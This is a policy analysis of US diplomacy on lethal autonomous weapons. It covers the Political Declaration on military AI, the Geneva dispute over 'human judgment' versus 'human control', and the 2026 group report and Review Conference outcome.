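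The United States accepts the clause, and the Draft Articles echo its wording. In the 2024 submission, the United States connected the clause to the US military's practice of relying on five principles when no specific rule applies: military necessity, humanity, distinction, proportionality and honor. These principles can guide answers to new ethical questions about autonomous weapons. But the United States reasoned that if a technology protects civilians better, using it is likely more ethical than not using it.

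That reading makes the ethical question depend largely on how many civilians a weapon harms, and it does not address the objection about dignity, which would apply even to a weapon that killed only soldiers. But the clause does not name any weapon, and governments have no agreed way to measure the public conscience, so it is more persuasive as a reason to write a prohibition than as proof that one already exists.

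### The Political Declaration

The fourth text, the Political Declaration, did not need consensus in Geneva, because each government could choose whether to endorse it. Bonnie Jenkins, the Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security, launched it on February 16, 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague. Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023) quoted her inviting "all states" to join in implementing international norms.

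This approach also attracted few governments at first. The February version of the declaration contained twelve practices, one of which called for human control and involvement in decisions about using nuclear weapons. By late October, the United States had not announced any endorsing states. Palayer and Bruun report that some governments were reluctant to endorse a text that seemed to legitimize nuclear weapons. The revised version, released in November, dropped the nuclear provision and had ten measures. The change made the declaration easier to endorse but removed one of its most concrete commitments.

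Steene and Jenks (2023) reproduce the declaration's ten measures with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Under these measures, states should ensure their militaries adopt the principles, take steps such as legal reviews to keep the use of AI lawful, and have senior officials oversee applications with serious consequences. They should minimize unintended bias, require appropriate care from personnel, and use methods and data that their own defense staff can audit. They should also train the people who use the systems, define each system's uses, test it throughout its life, and build in safeguards such as the ability to shut it down.

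The measures apply to all military AI, including software for payroll, recruitment and intelligence analysis. This was the declaration's main advantage over the Geneva texts. If an algorithm mistakes a hospital for a military base and an officer orders the strike, the weapon may not be autonomous, so rules written only for autonomous weapons might not apply. The declaration would still call for testing the algorithm and training the officer.

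The declaration has no legal force. The endorsing states pledge to implement the measures and to release "appropriate information" about how they do so, but the auditing measure gives outsiders no right to inspect anything. Stop Killer Robots called the declaration feeble. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, told Breaking Defense that any state could endorse the principles and then violate them "with impunity." States can also violate treaties, but doing so is unlawful.

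The US government presented the declaration as a complement to the Geneva talks, and states that endorsed it could still seek a treaty. Austria sponsored the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and also helped lead the follow-up work on the declaration. Endorsing states held their first plenary meeting in March 2024 and set up working groups on testing and safeguards, on training and documentation, and on legal review and senior oversight.

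The number of endorsing states rose quickly after the revision. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, reported 47 in late November 2023. The total was above 50 by May 2024 and reached 58 by the end of that year, according to Palayer and Bruun.

The Legal Adviser's role is not well documented. The State Department's arms control bureau released the declaration. Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser who helped develop it, and Jenks, an Army legal adviser who did not, credit civilian and military staff at both departments, as well as allies and partners, but do not mention the Office of the Legal Adviser. The usual clearance process suggests that the office's attorneys reviewed the declaration, because it describes states' legal obligations.

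The declaration lost momentum when the administration changed in 2025. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published shortly before the February 2026 summit, reported that the process had stopped but did not report a formal US withdrawal. In the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), the administration claimed to set the "gold standard" for responsible military AI and rejected efforts to control AI through the United Nations, but did not mention the declaration.

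*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that the United States also voted against the 2025 UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI. It had supported earlier resolutions on both. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI strategy that, according to Just Security, limits the military's use of AI only to "any lawful use." Many of the declaration's measures, such as auditable data and senior oversight, were meant to go beyond what the United States thinks the law requires.

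Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that 35 countries supported the outcome of the February summit. The United States did not endorse it. In November 2026 the United States still opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons and favored voluntary guidelines, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026), although work on its own voluntary declaration had stopped.

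## The dispute over human control and the 2026 outcome

According to Just Security, the hardest issue in the Geneva talks was what role people must keep in the use of autonomous weapons. Most governments wanted a rule keeping the weapons under "meaningful human control" at all times. The United States accepted "human judgment" but rejected "human control." By September 2026 the dispute had narrowed to whether the word "human" should modify "control" or only "judgment."

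The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" comes from DoD Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 after a working group studied how the US military already used autonomy. Under the directive, weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise those levels of judgment. The Pentagon kept the wording when it revised the directive in 2023.

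### Judgment versus control

The fullest defense of the phrase is in the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the GGE. It describes an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but exercises little or no judgment, reflexively pressing a button to approve the strikes the weapon recommends. The Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is the opposite case. When it detects that an aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control from the pilot, avoids the crash and then gives control back. The aircraft does what the pilot would have wanted, even while the pilot is not in control.

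From these cases the United States concluded that the aim should be to make weapons carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and that control is one means of doing so and should not be "an end in itself." It added in the paper that control systems vary too much between weapons for a general standard to be useful, and that IHL has never contained one. It also argued that "smart" weapons give armed forces more control over the use of force, because their sensors and software let people set when, where and how they strike.

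The operator pressing the button shows that control alone is not enough, but that doesn't make control unnecessary. Few campaigners would call that operator's control meaningful. The collision system shows that software can serve people's intentions by overriding their control. But a pilot's wish not to hit the ground hardly ever changes, whereas a commander may want to call off an attack after seeing who is standing beside the target. The 2018 paper recognizes this problem, noting that if a cease-fire begins after a commander authorizes an attack, the attack may become an "unintended engagement" even though the target was authorized. The directive therefore requires designers to make weapons that complete an attack within the time the commander intended, or else stop or request further input from an operator.

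### Does "appropriate" set a minimum?

The United States says "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right amount of human judgment can differ between weapons, battlefields, and even functions of the same weapon. Critics reply that this standard sets no minimum. Stop Killer Robots told the GGE on September 1, 2026 that the required level should not vary from case to case and should be "sufficient," according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session. "Sufficient" is no more exact than "appropriate," but the critics' position becomes more definite when they list what people must always be able to do.

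Ireland's version, the most precise offered that day, would require people to keep the judgment needed to determine that a weapon's effects will comply with IHL, and "the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system." Ireland wanted to prevent a single decision made before activation from replacing human judgment indefinitely, but it said the requirement did not mean constant direct control.

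The Phalanx, a defensive gun, fires at incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could, so the United States considers less human involvement more appropriate for it. Singapore made a similar argument against Ireland's text, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, saying that an operator has no time to intervene meaningfully when threats arrive within seconds. That is a strong objection to requiring approval of each shot, but a Phalanx crew can still decide when to switch the gun on and can switch it off when a friendly aircraft approaches. If Ireland's "capacity" means no more than that, the gun meets both the US and Irish standards.

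A loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack, is a harder case. Suppose a commander sends one over a city for six hours to look for a mobile missile launcher, and after two hours a crowd gathers in the search area. Ireland's text would require that someone be able to recall the weapon. The US standard would probably require more human involvement here than for a Phalanx, but it doesn't specify how much. A commander who had limited the search area, duration and type of target before launch, and had judged the risk in good faith, might satisfy it without being able to recall the weapon. The directive's time limit would make little difference if the commander had intended a six-hour search.

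Under a recall requirement, an enemy could make the munition abort by jamming its radio link. Turkey argued in September that weapons must be able to complete their missions when communications fail. The International Committee of the Red Cross said IHL does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in each attack. It wanted autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as the launcher, because these are less likely to have become civilian by the time the weapon strikes. That limit would reduce the danger of a six-hour search, but it would not protect a crowd standing around a real launcher.

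The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis by two outside scholars, also doubts that flexible standards survive a long war. It cites Israel's use of Lavender, a system that generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza. Operators often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike. Lavender recommended targets to people and was not an autonomous weapon, and the rules in Gaza differed from US doctrine, but those operators closely resemble the one in the 2018 paper. A US lawyer could use that paper's reasoning to criticize them, but the US standard sets no minimum for how long operators must spend or how much information they must have.

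### The rolling text

From 2024 the GGE worked on a rolling text, a single draft that the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) warned that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus," so delegates could trade a phrase in one paragraph for a phrase in another.

The central phrase was "context-appropriate human judgment and control." Sweden later said that many states had already compromised by accepting it instead of "meaningful human control." Delegates still disagreed about what the compromise phrase meant. Even so, 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details of Elements* (2025). By the end of the March 2026 session,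 more than 70 states had said so, according to the peace organization WILPF.

According to the Lieber Institute's analysis, the United States rejected the term "human control" at that session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The proposal did not meet the other side's main concern, because a commander can take great care before launching a weapon and still have no means of stopping it afterward.

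By late August the draft referred to "human judgment and control with regard to LAWS" and stated that this "does not imply constant direct human control." The chair then suggested "control and human judgment" instead, telling delegates that putting "human" directly before "control" had caused ambiguity. Israel had objected that the old order made it easy to read the phrase as requiring ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. Portugal feared that the new order would let others claim that control did not require a human. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the same session, asked for "human" to apply to both nouns.

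The United States welcomed the change. Its delegate said that militaries had built automated measures of control into weapons for decades, and that these gave effect to human judgments. The delegate also said the GGE had never agreed on the term "human control." In its 2023 report, the group had agreed that "control" was needed to uphold compliance with IHL, but had not specified whose control. The new phrase thus combined "control," which the United States had already accepted, with the word it preferred.

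The chair had paired the reversal with a sentence allowing people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine that using the weapon will comply with IHL. The United States objected to the condition. It said the law requires people to make certain judgments in good faith but does not require a specific determination of legal compliance, which may not always be possible in practice. It suggested saying instead that people exercise judgment about what the rules require and put that judgment into effect through control, including measures taken before they use the weapon.

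The delegates also disagreed about the measures that followed. These included a responsible chain of command, limits on target type, duration and area, a rule that only people may change the mission's parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. The Red Cross called them a minimum for every autonomous weapon. The United States preferred a longer list from which states could choose. Its delegate said it was difficult to see how the rule on mission parameters and the ability to deactivate the weapon belonged on a list limited to measures that are always necessary.

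The 2012 directive required clear procedures for trained operators to "activate and deactivate system functions." The Pentagon's own policy was therefore close to what US diplomats would not accept as a universal legal requirement.

### What the GGE adopted

On September 3 the chair circulated a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, the US delegate said the draft was a sufficient basis for moving forward and that the main remaining task was to state the law accurately. The chair sent the paragraphs on human control to an informal meeting that evening, so the public record doesn't show who made which concessions.

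The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, records the chair saying at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference the following week that the report contained a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict. The reference to armed conflict follows language from the CCW's preamble that the United States had recommended on September 1 in place of a broader reference to international law. The US delegate praised the paragraphs for explaining why control and human judgment are necessary to comply with IHL.

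The consensus did not settle the legal status of the phrase "control and human judgment." Shortly before adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the phrase set no legal standard beyond existing IHL, according to the United Nations transcript of September 4. The United States had taken the same view three days earlier. A state that favors a treaty can still cite the report as evidence that every government present considered both control and human judgment necessary.

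The GGE also finally agreed on a characterization of the weapons, based on what a system can do regardless of what its designers intended. The chair explained that a weapon falls outside the characterization if the attack's planners have selected the particular formation it will strike. If they choose only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, the weapon is covered. This is close to the Pentagon's distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and the United States named it as one of the group's two main advances.

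Treaty supporters were less satisfied. Austria said that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. France said the missing elements included limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Turkey was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters on the final afternoon, so the limits may have been removed that night. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the executive director of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. The transcripts support part of the accusation, because the United States openly argued against making some of the measures universal, but they do not show that it was responsible for each deletion.

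### The November Review Conference

The GGE recommended that the Review Conference endorse its elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. At the preparatory meeting the United States asked for a mandate lasting several years, with more sessions each year and subgroups for legal and technical questions. It also wanted states to exchange information voluntarily about how they apply IHL to these weapons. Its delegate spoke of developing an "instrument" without saying whether it should be binding.

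Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It called human control important for compliance with IHL, but said each state should choose the form of that control. Russia could use the term "human control", which Washington resisted, because this interpretation would require very little of states.

Austria said another mandate for discussion would solve nothing and called for negotiations on a protocol. Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument but was open to combining binding and political commitments. Panama proposed cutting the meetings to at most five days a year if governments merely renewed the old mandate.

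The treaty's supporters had another route, because Article 8 of the CCW lets a majority of parties require a conference to negotiate a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties among the states ready to negotiate on the draft, one more than the 65 needed for a majority of 128. However, readiness to negotiate is not a formal request for a conference, and a treaty without the main military powers would leave out many of the countries most likely to use the weapons.

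On November 21, governments agreed to begin work on international rules and gave experts two years to write them, but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The article also reported that the United States had wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement.

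### What changed between administrations

The US legal argument hardly changed between administrations. In 2024, under President Biden, the United States told the UN Secretary-General that human judgment over force was distinct from human control over the weapon. It repeated, almost word for word, the examples of the reflexive operator and the collision system in the 2018 paper from President Trump's first term. In 2025 and 2026, under Trump again, US delegates still argued that existing IHL did not require a fixed standard of control.

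The US attitude to the UN outside the GGE changed more. The 2024 submission responded to a General Assembly resolution that asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the United States called this a "valuable opportunity." In 2025 it voted against the Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, after supporting earlier ones. The Biden administration had also warned that work outside the GGE could lead to "fragmentation," so the vote took an existing concern much further. Inside the GGE, where it could block any text, the second Trump administration kept negotiating and joined the consensus.

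### Rewriting the directive

The Trump administration may still change the standard. On June 5, 2026, the President issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. According to Just Security, the stated purpose was to have the military adopt AI that will "respect the chain of command and operational authorities." That purpose concerns who commands the systems and doesn't indicate how much judgment a commander must exercise before using one. The deadline fell on September 3, the day the chair circulated the revised draft in Geneva.

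A rewrite of the directive that keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" would leave the US diplomatic position largely intact. If the Pentagon dropped or weakened the phrase, US delegates could still argue from IHL, which requires people to make judgments about distinction and proportionality regardless of the directive. But they would lose their main evidence that a flexible national standard can restrain the use of these weapons without a treaty. The United States also endorsed the necessity of human judgment in September, and other governments could ask how the new policy fits with that.

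Congress may add a different standard. At the end of August, the House and Senate texts of the annual defense bill contained provisions on autonomous weapons, including a requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Responsibility differs from judgment because an operator who reflexively presses the button could be fully responsible for every strike without having thought about any of them.
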